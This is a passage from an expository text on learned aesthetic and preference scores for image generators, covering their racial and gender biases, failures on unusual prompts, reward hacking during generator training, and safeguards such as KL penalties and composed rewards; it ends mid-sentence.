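A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify race or gender. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored matched sets of generated people who differed mainly in apparent race or gender. On average, HPSv2 and ImageReward scored White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained an unflattering word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the preference models and CLIP tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States.

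Abdel Magid and colleagues also adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise the scores. They first searched for noise that would make it draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor. After they raised the HPSv2 score, a classifier labeled as White 89% of the people who had not looked White at the start. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Raising PickScore increased the share of sexualized pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

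The generator may cause some of the shift towards White faces. The starting noise was unusual enough that it took a special search to find, so almost any adjustment might bring back the kind of doctor the generator normally draws. But this doesn't easily explain why HPSv2 had a much larger effect than CLIP, or why adjusting the noise to *lower* the scores preserved people's apparent race better.

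Xu tested the LAION predictor by lightening and darkening the skin in real photographs, and ran the same test on three preference models. PickScore, like the LAION predictor, gave lower scores when lightness changed, whether on the skin or elsewhere. ImageReward's response was too weak to be sure of, and HPSv2's was negligible.

Xu describes the pattern in the LAION predictor and PickScore as a preference for fidelity rather than for a particular skin tone. That description doesn't fully fit even PickScore, because strong blurring raised its scores.

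These findings seem to conflict with Abdel Magid and colleagues' results, especially for HPSv2, but Xu says they neither confirm nor refute those results. Lightening someone's skin doesn't change their hair or the shape of their face, so a model could ignore skin lightness and still give White people higher scores because of other features.

Xu's design is better for testing a single property because almost everything else in the picture stays the same, but it can't test race as viewers perceive it. The matched sets come closer to testing that, but Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the people in them sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so the scores alone can't show which difference is responsible.

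Abdel Magid and colleagues' rankings come from generated people, and Xu's results suggest they may not hold for photographs. When Xu repeatedly used HPSv2 to pick the highest-scoring of four versions of a generated face, the picked faces were 14 degrees darker than randomly picked ones on a standard scale of skin tone, but with real photographs they were 4 degrees lighter than random picks.

People use these scores mostly to judge or improve generated pictures, so even if White faces score higher only because a generator draws them more cleanly, raising the score will still tend to produce more White faces.

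### Scoring outside the training data

Guo and colleagues also ran HPSv3 on about 10,000 paintings, with captions written by a language model. The average score was 5.86, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. The paintings' average would come tenth out of twelve on Ma and colleagues' published ranking, where Flux averages 10.43 and the older Stable Diffusion XL averages 8.20. BLIP scored the match between captions and paintings as almost perfect, so bad captions can't explain the low scores.

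This comparison has the same problem as comparing Birkhoff's score for a Ming jar with his score for "Kubla Khan". The generators' averages come from different prompts than the paintings' scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A fairer test would have generators make pictures from the paintings' captions, then compare each picture with the original painting.

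Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,928 photographs from the AVA contest collection that had apparently deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that included the effect and one that left it out, and a generator made a clean picture from the second. They then scored both pictures against the first caption. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, even though only the photograph had the requested effect.

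Taken literally, a lead of 5.90 means that 99.7% of people would choose the clean picture. Guo and colleagues didn't ask people to choose, but that figure is hard to believe when the prompt explicitly asks for the effect.

Like Birkhoff's measure, HPSv3 therefore seems to work badly outside the class of objects it was fitted to. Its training data included 57,759 real photographs, but Ma and colleagues chose only the top 10% in each category according to an aesthetic predictor, which probably excluded most deliberately blurred or grainy ones. Birkhoff knew when he was moving to a new class and wrote new rules for it, whereas HPSv3 scores any picture with any prompt. It also estimates the uncertainty of each score, but Ma and colleagues added this to deal with inconsistent annotators, not to warn about unfamiliar pictures.

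These failures are easier to identify than those of Birkhoff's formula because the picture can be compared with the prompt. If someone asks for a grainy photograph, one without grain is wrong regardless of anyone's taste. When viewers disagreed with Birkhoff's formula, his defenders could say that the viewers were expressing a preference instead of judging beauty.

The failures may also be easier to correct. Birkhoff's vase formula had no term for curvature, so changing its weights could not have made it respond to how strongly a vase curves. CLIP's results show that a model can detect when an image matches a prompt for an unpretty picture, so giving that match more weight may be part of the remedy. This would not help with details the prompt doesn't specify, such as a doctor's race or how attractive a face is.

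## Training image generators to raise an aesthetic score

Training a generator to raise a learned aesthetic score is a harder test of the score than using it to rate existing pictures, because the generator's pictures can become unlike any that people rated.

### From noise to a picture

Most text-to-image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and adjust a neural network until it can predict the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. This teaches the network to imitate its training pictures, whether or not people like them. To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise, uses the network and the prompt to predict the noise, and removes some of it. It repeats the prediction and removal, often about 50 times.

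Developers can then train the network further to raise a score, and there are two main ways to do it.

Reinforcement learning uses only the score itself. Black, Janner and colleagues introduced a widely used version, called DDPO, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Each denoising step includes a little randomness, so the same prompt can lead to many pictures. Suppose the generator draws four foxes, which score 5.2, 5.6, 6.1 and 6.3. The average is 5.8, so training makes the steps that led to the last two foxes more likely and the steps that led to the first two less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on how far the score is from the average:

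adjustment = (score − average) × Σ gradient of log *p*(step)

Here *p*(step) is the probability that the generator gave to a step it took, and the sum covers all the steps that produced one picture. The scorer can be anything that returns a number, including a program that measures file size.

The other way is to backpropagate through the scorer, using its gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The computer traces these effects back through the generator to work out how to adjust each of its weights. This method learns much faster than reinforcement learning because it gets a value for every pixel instead of one number per picture. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called DRaFT and reports that it raised the LAION predictor's score more than 200 times faster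 than DDPO. Tracing the effects back through only the last denoising step worked better than going through all 50.

### What DDPO and DRaFT produced

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion using the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION predictor's score as the reward. The generator stopped making naturalistic pictures and made artistic drawings instead. They note that the highest-rated pictures in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so the change is not very surprising. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether someone who types "wolf" wants a drawing.

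Other rewards had stranger results. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for having large compressed files, the pictures eventually turned into noise. In another experiment, prompts asked for a certain number of animals, a vision-and-language model described each picture, and the reward depended on how well the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

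With DRaFT, pictures improved at first, then became nearly identical. Clark and colleagues interpret this as a sign of deficiencies in the score. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that maximizing the average reward reduces variety, whatever the reward is. If two equally good styles of fox score 8.0 and 7.9, a generator that alternates between them averages 7.95, while one that always uses the first averages 8.0, so training favors dropping the second style. Even a perfect measure of beauty would have this effect if one picture were slightly more beautiful than all the others. Loss of variety is therefore weak evidence that a score is wrong, and a decline in the quality of individual pictures would be stronger evidence.

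Clark and colleagues also trained generators on one preference model and scored the results with another. Stable Diffusion's average HPSv2 score started at 0.270. Training on HPSv2 raised it to 0.354, but training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. Some of the larger gain may be real improvement that PickScore doesn't reward, but much of it is probably specific to HPSv2.

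### A score that rises while two others fall

A held-out score is an easy way to check for reward hacking. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) published one of the clearest examples of this check in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. They used a version of Flux that makes a picture in one step, and adjusted its starting noise 500 times to raise the LAION predictor's score for pictures of animals. The generator itself stayed unchanged. They used ImageReward and HPSv2 as held-out scores.

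| Adjustments | LAION predictor (optimized) | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 0.83 | 0.2958 |
| 100 | 6.39 | 0.40 | 0.2726 |
| 200 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 0.2679 |
| 300 | 7.42 | 0.34 | 0.2645 |
| 400 | 7.82 | 0.35 | 0.2639 |
| 500 | 8.11 | 0.35 | 0.2641 |

The final score of 8.11 is a full point above the median for Edouard Cortès's paintings of Paris streets, which the predictor rates very highly. But the pictures had developed cartoon-like artifacts. Applied to the fall in ImageReward's score, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that about 62% of people would choose the original picture over the final one.

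Most of the decline happened early, although Hwang and colleagues describe it as steady. The first 100 adjustments produced only 19% of the gain in the LAION score but 89% of the fall in ImageReward and 73% of the fall in HPSv2. After that, the LAION score rose by another 1.7 points while the held-out scores changed little. If all three scores rose together at first, that must have ended before the first check, so stopping at a moderate score such as 6.4 would not have avoided the decline.

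A high LAION score is possible without this damage. When Hwang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the starting noise looking random, the LAION score reached 8.44 and both held-out scores ended close to where they had started. But the gain of almost 2.5 points in the LAION score did not clearly improve either of them.

Optimizing PickScore, with 60 other prompts and no penalty, gave better results. PickScore rose from 0.2246 to 0.2445, and the held-out scores also rose, ImageReward from 0.48 to 0.52 and HPSv2 from 0.2752 to 0.2876. Nearly all of the held-out gains came in the first 300 adjustments. The three scores may have risen together because they all come from preference models, but these models may also share mistakes. For instance, PickScore and HPS models both give higher scores to images with attractive faces, so a generator that made every face prettier could pass a check against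 held-out scores like these.

### Four rewards and one kind of mistake

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of four rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, instead of by diffusion. The rewards used in reinforcement learning were HPSv2; an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt; a model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt; and HPSv2 combined with the object detector.

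Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the LAION score but lowered the scores from the detector and the prompt-matching model. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching model raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPSv2, the LAION score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains. PickScore and two other held-out scores did not rise consistently under any reward.

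HPSv2 led to pictures with vivid, oversaturated colors, while the detector and the prompt-matching model led to plain scenes with an object in the middle. But all four rewards led to structural mistakes, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then checked whether the scorers could detect such mistakes. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing an artifact. HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, about what guessing would achieve. The LAION predictor did so in only 84, fewer than guessing would be likely to produce. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, with 133 pairs right and 7 ties. If a scorer can't tell a warped racket from a normal one, training on its score won't push the generator toward drawing rackets properly.

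To remedy this, Hong and colleagues add a reward called ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-and-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of the answer "no" as the score. A program repeatedly rewrote the question to make the answers more accurate, using about 200 example pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. This may overstate its accuracy, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether these pairs were separate from the pictures used to improve the question.

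The final test used GPT-4o to grade pictures from a smaller and a larger version of Janus-Pro.

| Generator | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Smaller, trained on HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Smaller, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Larger, before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Larger, trained on HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
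| Larger, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

As expected, training the larger model on HPSv2 made its pictures more attractive but less realistic, and slightly worse at matching the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but made the pictures somewhat less attractive.

The smaller model doesn't fit this pattern. Training it on any of the rewards, including HPSv2, improved all three of its grades. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps. It's also possible that GPT-4o graded a version saved before the damage set in. The HPSv2 runs began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps, and Hong and colleagues don't say which version it graded. In either case, the grades show that a reward with serious blind spots can still improve a generator, though they come from a language model and no people compared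 the final pictures.

### When tiny changes raise the score

Many scorers are sensitive to changes people can hardly see. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) blame reward hacking on this sensitivity and compare it to adversarial attacks, which alter a picture almost invisibly to make a classifier mislabel it.

Such small changes can matter because their effects on the score add up. A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 brightness values, usually with 256 possible levels each. Suppose changing one value by one level changes the score by two millionths of a point. If we change every value by one level in whichever direction raises the score, the total gain is about 1.6 points, and nobody would notice the difference in the picture. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.002. The scorer's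 gradient gives the direction to change each value so that the effects add up instead.

A generator can't choose every pixel independently, so the result is more likely to be a texture or a color cast across the whole picture. Clark and colleagues, for example, trained a generator to draw mice, dogs and bears that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures.

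Kim and Sim call a score sharp at a picture if a small change to the picture can lower the score a lot. They measure sharpness by moving the picture a fixed, tiny distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then recording the drop. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its HPSv2 score, they found that PickScore and ImageReward tended to be lower when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. These correlations fit their explanation but don't establish it, because the quantities could correlate just by drifting over the training run, even if none affected the others.

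Their remedy nudges both the picture and the generator's weights in the directions that lower the score fastest, then calculates the training gradient from there. A gain that depends on a precise pattern of pixels mostly disappears after the nudge, so training reinforces it less.

The table shows average scores on one set of test prompts for three training methods, all of which used the gradient of the scorer HPSv2. "Flattened" means the method was combined with Kim and Sim's remedy.

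| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.13 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.90 |

The remedy raised every score for every method. But by these measures there was little reward hacking to fix, since ordinary training lowered only one held-out score, PickScore with AlignProp. With AlignProp, the remedy also raised HPSv2.1, which is from the same family as the reward, by 7 points. If the remedy worked mainly by preventing false gains, we might expect the training score to rise less. It may partly be a better way to train, which would be useful but would not show that sharpness causes reward hacking.

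Seventeen people also compared pictures from two larger generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the flattened version to ordinary reward training for looks in 57–65% of comparisons and for match to the prompt in 57–68%. These results don't show whether either version beat the untrained generator. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study was too small to be conclusive.

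Sharpness also doesn't explain some of the clearest failures. DDPO and Hong and colleagues' experiments never used the scorer's gradient, yet they produced warped rackets and lettering that misspelled "six turtles" as "sixx ttutttas". Reinforcement learning can still drift into a sharp region by trial and error, but that lettering doesn't look like a delicate pattern of pixels, and slightly different lettering would presumably have scored as well. A score can be smooth and still be wrong over a wide range of pictures, as HPSv3 seems to be when a prompt asks for grain or blur, and flattening the score would do little to correct such errors.

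### Targets that no picture can reach

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also tested preference models on detailed pictures, offer another explanation in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They point out that the highest achievable score depends on the prompt. For example, the best possible picture of a plain gray wall might score 6, and the best picture of a sunset 8. They argue that existing methods push every picture towards one global target, so the generator uses shortcuts when improving the picture can't raise the score that far.

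The loss that they attribute to these methods is

loss = *C* − weighted sum of the scores

where *C* is the global target. But *C* is a constant, so changing it from 8 to 80 would have no effect on the gradient or on what the generator learns. The target itself can't be the problem in this formula. What may be a problem is that training has no stopping point. Even when the gray wall is as good as it can be, the loss still rewards any change that raises its score.

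Ba and colleagues also tested separate targets directly by giving each prompt its own target, estimated from 50 sample pictures, and leaving out the other parts of their method. Of the resulting pictures, 28–30% beat the original generator's on both of their two most accurate scorers, compared with 26–30% for various mixtures of rewards with one global target. So separate targets alone made almost no difference. Their full method reached 48%, but it also dropped the less accurate scorers during training and calculated the loss differently.

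Their second explanation is that less accurate scorers are easier to exploit. CLIP correctly predicted 60% of human choices across two datasets, HPS 73%, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, about 88% each. When they trained on CLIP alone for 400 steps, CLIP's score rose by 7.3% and ICT's by 6.2%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. It seems reasonable that a more accurate scorer leaves fewer ways to raise the score without improving the image. But accuracy on ordinary choices doesn't guarantee this, as HPSv3's failures with unpretty prompts show.

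The sharpness account and the weak-scorer account can both be true, since the first concerns how precisely the generator must aim to get a false gain and the second concerns how many false gains there are. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing scorers that are equally accurate but differ in sharpness, using both reinforcement learning and gradients. None of these studies did that.

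### Where people saw an improvement

The best evidence of real gains comes from a study in which Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, judging how well they matched the prompt and how attractive they were. The annotators preferred the full method's pictures to those of the original generator, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 76% of the time. Ba and colleagues drew 300 prompts for the study, but every win rate they report is a multiple of 1/93, so each probably rests on only 93 comparisons. Even so, the true figure is very likely above 65%, which is a substantial improvement.

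They also compared their generator with ones trained in simpler ways. They didn't compare those with the original generator, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of what people would have chosen.

| Generator | Wins for Ba and colleagues' method against it | Estimated wins for it against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 50% |
| Trained on HP only | 61% | 67% |
| Trained on HPS only | 74% | 53% |
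| Trained on all four scorers together | 80% | 45% |

With so few comparisons, each estimate could easily be off by 15 points. Training on the more accurate HP scorer probably helped, while training on HPS may have made no difference. HPS gave the HPS-trained generator the higher score for 88% of pictures, although on a different set of prompts. The gain in the score was therefore probably much larger than the gain people saw.

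Ba and colleagues chose the best saved version of each generator, so these figures describe each one at its best point in training. Their training curves show that generators trained on a single score collapsed quickly after that point. After 200 steps of the CLIP-only run, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, while HPS and HP had barely changed. HPS and HP clearly declined later in the run.

Black and colleagues found a similar turning point when they trained on ImageReward and used the LAION predictor as the held-out score. They judged the pictures to be good after 20,000 queries to the scorer. By 25,000, the LAION score had started to fall for one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", though not severely. They had no general rule for when to stop, so in their main experiments they inspected the output and picked the last version before the pictures got worse.

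Reward training can also fix mistakes that have little to do with beauty. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the original generator's images matched the prompt less than half the time, while the trained generator's images almost always did. The trained generator also added detail when the prompt specified a simple drawing.

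### Finding the highest-scoring picture

We can sometimes work out which object will score highest on a written formula before anyone makes it. Examples are the square for Birkhoff's formula and noise for a reward for large files.

It is much harder to work out which picture a learned score would rate highest. The LAION predictor is a partial exception because it is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers CLIP produces for an image. If we limit the overall size of those numbers, we can calculate which list would score highest. But we can't tell from the list whether any picture produces it, or what that picture would look like. For a preference model, the highest-scoring picture also depends on the prompt.

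Researchers therefore have to search for high-scoring pictures, and what they find depends on the generator and the search method, as it did when den Heijer and Eiben evolved pictures. Optimizing for the LAION predictor's score produced artistic drawings with DDPO and cartoon-like artifacts with Hwang and colleagues' unpenalized search. Neither result is necessarily close to the maximum score. Hwang and colleagues' search reached 8.11 without the penalty and 8.44 with it, using the same generator and number of adjustments, so the first search had missed higher-scoring pictures. Even if a search finds only attractive pictures, a longer or different search may find ugly ones with higher scores.

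## Safeguards against exploiting the score

One safeguard is to train on several scores at once, so that a picture exploiting one score loses points on another. A simple average can fail at this, as den Heijer and Eiben found when one formula outweighed the other two. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combined four scores more carefully in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* and had the public vote on the results.

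When the generator FLUX.2-dev was trained on a preference score alone, the score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. The pictures also left out more and more of what the prompts asked for. This can happen because, in a single score, better looks can make up for a missing object.

### Four scores

The preference score comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare pictures without knowing which generators made them. The votes cover more than 100 generators.

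The score for requested content is based on yes/no questions that a language model wrote from each of 10,000 training prompts, about 18 per prompt. A vision-and-language model answers the questions by looking at the picture, and the score is the share of yeses. If a prompt asks for tiny skulls and the picture has none, the question about their size automatically counts as a no.

A generator can exploit this checklist too. One prompt was for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained to satisfy preferences and include requested content added a solid wooden horse, probably because a solid toy is easier to recognize. So Ban and colleagues use another checklist to penalize unwanted additions. It applies only to the 31% of prompts that leave no room for extras, such as one for a spaceship with no background. For other prompts, extras may be welcome, such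 as flowers in an Impressionist picture of a country road.

The hacking penalty is based on 205 failures of a generator trained on the other three scores. Two recurring problems were garbled lettering that nobody had requested and photorealism where the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. The penalty includes a detector question for each. The photorealism check compares the picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to detect from one picture.

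### Adding the scores up

Ban and colleagues put the preference, content and additions scores on a common scale by expressing each as standard deviations above or below the batch average, then add them with equal weights. Den Heijer and Eiben had suggested rescaling their formulas before averaging them, also to make the scales comparable.

The hacking penalty cancels a positive preference score instead of adding a fourth term to the sum. Suppose a picture is 1.5 standard deviations above average on preference, 0.2 above on requested content and 0.3 below on additions, for a total of 1.4. If a detector finds garbled lettering, the preference score becomes 0 and the total drops to −0.1. A negative preference score stays as it is, and a picture without garbled lettering gets no bonus.

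Ban and colleagues also tried adding the detectors' results to the total score, so that pictures earned points for passing. They used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare each trained generator's pictures with those of the original generator. The version with the veto won 63% of comparisons and the additive version won 53%. With PickScore as the preference score, the figures were 57% and 42%. They attribute the additive version's lower win rates to the reward for passing a detector, which gives the generator one more target to exploit.

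The table shows how often the judges preferred each version to the original generator. The first two columns use 1,000 Arena prompts and have margins of error of about 2.5 points. The last column uses 791 prompts from a public benchmark.

| Trained on | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested content only | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Preference only | 51% | 42% | 53% |
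| Preference and requested content | 59% | 56% | 56% |
| Those two and the additions penalty | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| All four | 63% | 57% | 56% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66% | 57% | 60% |

Combining preference with requested content improved results in every column. The penalty for additions added five points with one judge and almost nothing elsewhere. Applying it to every prompt worked less well than applying it only to strict prompts (60% against 64% with Gemini).

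The hacking penalty did not raise the win rate, but it changed the reasons for winning. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of wins with the penalty and 3% without it. The generators trained with and without the penalty tended to lose on different prompts, which may be why averaging their weights produced a better generator than either.

These figures come from one training run per version, and Ban and colleagues chose the best of five saved checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little.

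### What the public preferred

The human evidence comes from blind votes on Arena. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after training on the first three scores, and the averaged generator reached 1,202. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. The last 12 points of that gain are within the margin of error, so the votes don't show that the hacking penalty and the averaging helped.

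Ideogram 4, a stronger generator, gained about 20 points, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. Training it on preference without checklists did much more harm, because a flawed score can degrade a good generator further. Gemini preferred the result to the original only 27% of the time.

This is the kind of check the test of maximum requires, because people judged pictures made after the generator had trained hard on the score. It provides less evidence about scope and agreement. The votes came from the same website as the preference model's training data, and the researchers all work for the company that runs the site. If visitors to the site tend to vote for attractive faces, as Mannering and colleagues' experiment suggests they might, a generator can gain votes by drawing more such faces.

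The hacking penalty also covers only problems that somebody has already noticed. The same was true when Ekárt and colleagues removed the noise ingredient from their evolving pictures.

### Staying close to the original generator

The KL penalty does not require anyone to identify the problem in advance. It lowers the reward as the trained generator moves away from the original one:

objective = average score − β × Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*))

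Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the trained generator makes picture *x*, *p*₀(*x*) is the original generator's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that Ross and colleagues used to compare a picture's contrasts with a bell curve. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the generator that would maximize this objective:

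*p*(*x*) is proportional to *p*₀(*x*) × e^(score / β)

Under the formula, pictures that the original generator rarely makes need higher scores to become common. If the original generator makes one picture a million times less often than another, the rarer picture's score must be higher by β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, for the trained generator to make both equally often. That is about 1.4 points when β = 0.1 and 13.8 points when β = 1.

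Most pictures that exploit a score are ones the original generator would rarely make, so the penalty directly discourages them. But it penalizes a beautiful picture in an unfamiliar style as much as an equally rare bad one. It also does little about faults already common in the original generator's pictures, such as drawing most doctors as White.

He and colleagues measured the drawback using Stable Diffusion 3.5, which they trained to draw the right objects in the right numbers and positions. The table gives results after 2,000 training steps. GARDO is their own method.

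| Generator | Object score (trained) | HPSv3 (held out) | PickScore (held out) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

The KL penalty prevented the fall in the held-out scores but reduced the gain in the object score by about 40%. The reward was not an aesthetic score, so the experiment shows that the penalty can preserve how good pictures look while a generator is trained for something else.

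*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty with PickScore as the reward. Training raised PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty but only to 21.84 with it, which is an eighth of the gain.

Both groups were proposing a replacement for the KL penalty and may not have found the penalty's best setting. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a replacement, but it compares several strengths of the KL penalty at the same object score. Strengthening the penalty from β = 1 to β = 3 raised the variety of pictures for each prompt from 0.163 to 0.184, still far below the original generator's 0.302. At β = 4 the generator no longer reached the target score of 0.95 in every run, so no setting tested kept both the score and the variety.

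### Penalizing only suspicious pictures

GARDO applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of pictures. It picks those whose percentile in the batch on the training reward most exceeds their average percentile on two other scorers, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. For example, a picture that beats 95% of its batch on the reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two has a gap of 0.95 − 0.35, or 0.60.

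GARDO also periodically replaces the reference generator with a recent copy of the one in training, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. The risk is that small moves away from each recent copy can add up to a large move away from the original.

A picture's advantage is the amount by which it beats the average score for its prompt. To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies this advantage by the picture's distance from the most similar picture in the group. If two pictures of foxes have the same positive advantage, the more unusual one gets more weight. GARDO does this only for pictures with above-average scores, so a strange but low-scoring picture gains nothing. This raised the measure of variety from 20.0 to 25.0, above the original generator's 21.8.

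GARDO reached the full object score and avoided about 85% of the fall in HPSv3. The ordinary KL penalty still gave higher HPSv3 and PickScore averages, so it remains the more cautious choice if slower progress is acceptable. He et al. also report improvements on the LAION predictor and ImageReward, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses both scorers to help select which pictures to penalize.

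The method makes a held-out score part of training. It works at the score's maximum as long as the scorers make different mistakes. In Mannering and colleagues' tests, the LAION predictor and ImageReward responded less to attractive faces than PickScore and HPSv2.1 did, so their scores might reveal a generator that makes every face prettier. If all the scorers overrate the same thing, their scores show no gap and the picture isn't penalized. Kim and Sim's remedy for sharp scores has a similar limit.

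### Retraining the score

Another safeguard could be to retrain the scorer on the pictures that exploit it. In Mao and colleagues' method, each prompt comes with eight reference pictures from another generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever the trained generator's pictures score higher on average than the references, the method retrains the scorer to rate the references higher. Machado, Romero and Manaris retrained their classifiers in a similar cycle with evolved pictures.

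Mao and colleagues asked 12 evaluators to compare pictures for 100 prompts. With PickScore as the reward, the evaluators preferred the new method to ordinary training on image quality 70% of the time. The new method beat the untrained Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics in 73% of comparisons but did worse on image quality. So retraining reduced the damage from PickScore but did not remove it.

They then replaced PickScore with a classifier built on DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions or ratings. The classifier learned to distinguish the reference pictures from the generator's. Evaluators preferred the resulting pictures to the untrained generator's for aesthetics 72% of the time, and also preferred them for quality and match to the prompt.

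The drawback is that the reference pictures now define what is good. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime. If a generator surpasses its reference pictures, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and lowers its scores. The safeguard addresses the problem of maximizing a score, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about what is beautiful, because someone must still choose whose reference pictures to use, just as they had to choose whose ratings to use.

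### Scoring a whole set of pictures

All the scores so far are computed on one picture at a time, so they can't detect a generator that draws nearly the same fox for every request. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores sets of pictures, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers. FID then compares the generated pictures with a set of real photographs, using the averages of those numbers and how they vary together. It is 0 when both match.

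A reliable FID usually takes about 50,000 pictures and gives a single number for the whole set, which is too little information for training. Li and colleagues therefore keep a set of 5,000 generated pictures, replace 50 with new ones, and recalculate the FID. They use the result as the reward for all 50 new pictures, so training favors the batches that bring the set closest to the reference photographs.

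Training with the new method reduced the FID from 8.30 to 5.77 on a generator that draws everyday objects and animals. Training on ImageReward instead raised it to 34.26 and produced much less varied pictures with odd rainbow patterns. The comparison favors the new method because FID was also its reward. A second distance, which was not used in training, fell from 230 to 165, which is better evidence that the pictures became more like the photographs. Neither distance measures whether people like the pictures more.

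Training a generator to match a set of images has a natural stopping point, unlike training it to maximize a score. But FID compares only the averages of image features and how those features vary together, and quite different sets can agree on both. The bell-curve measure in evolutionary art also rewarded matching a distribution, and bland pictures scored very well on it.

Passaro and colleagues add a reward for variety to ordinary score training and the KL penalty. In one version, the added reward for a picture is

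average distance from the trained generator's other pictures − average distance from the original generator's pictures

with all the pictures made from the same prompt. A picture with averages of 5 and 3 gets 2, while a near-copy with averages of 1 and 4 gets −3. When they trained generators to an object score of 0.96, variety was 0.174 with the KL penalty alone and between 0.193 and 0.225 with different versions of the added reward. That is up to 29% more, although still well below the original's 0.302. The method also preserves the original generator's biases, as Passaro and colleagues acknowledge.

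### Writing the criteria down

Nobody can read a preference model's weights to find out what it rewards. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, replace the model with a list of written criteria. A vision-and-language model looks at pairs of pictures, explains why people preferred one of each pair, and turns the explanations into general rules. Another such model then estimates the probability that a picture satisfies each rule, and the score is

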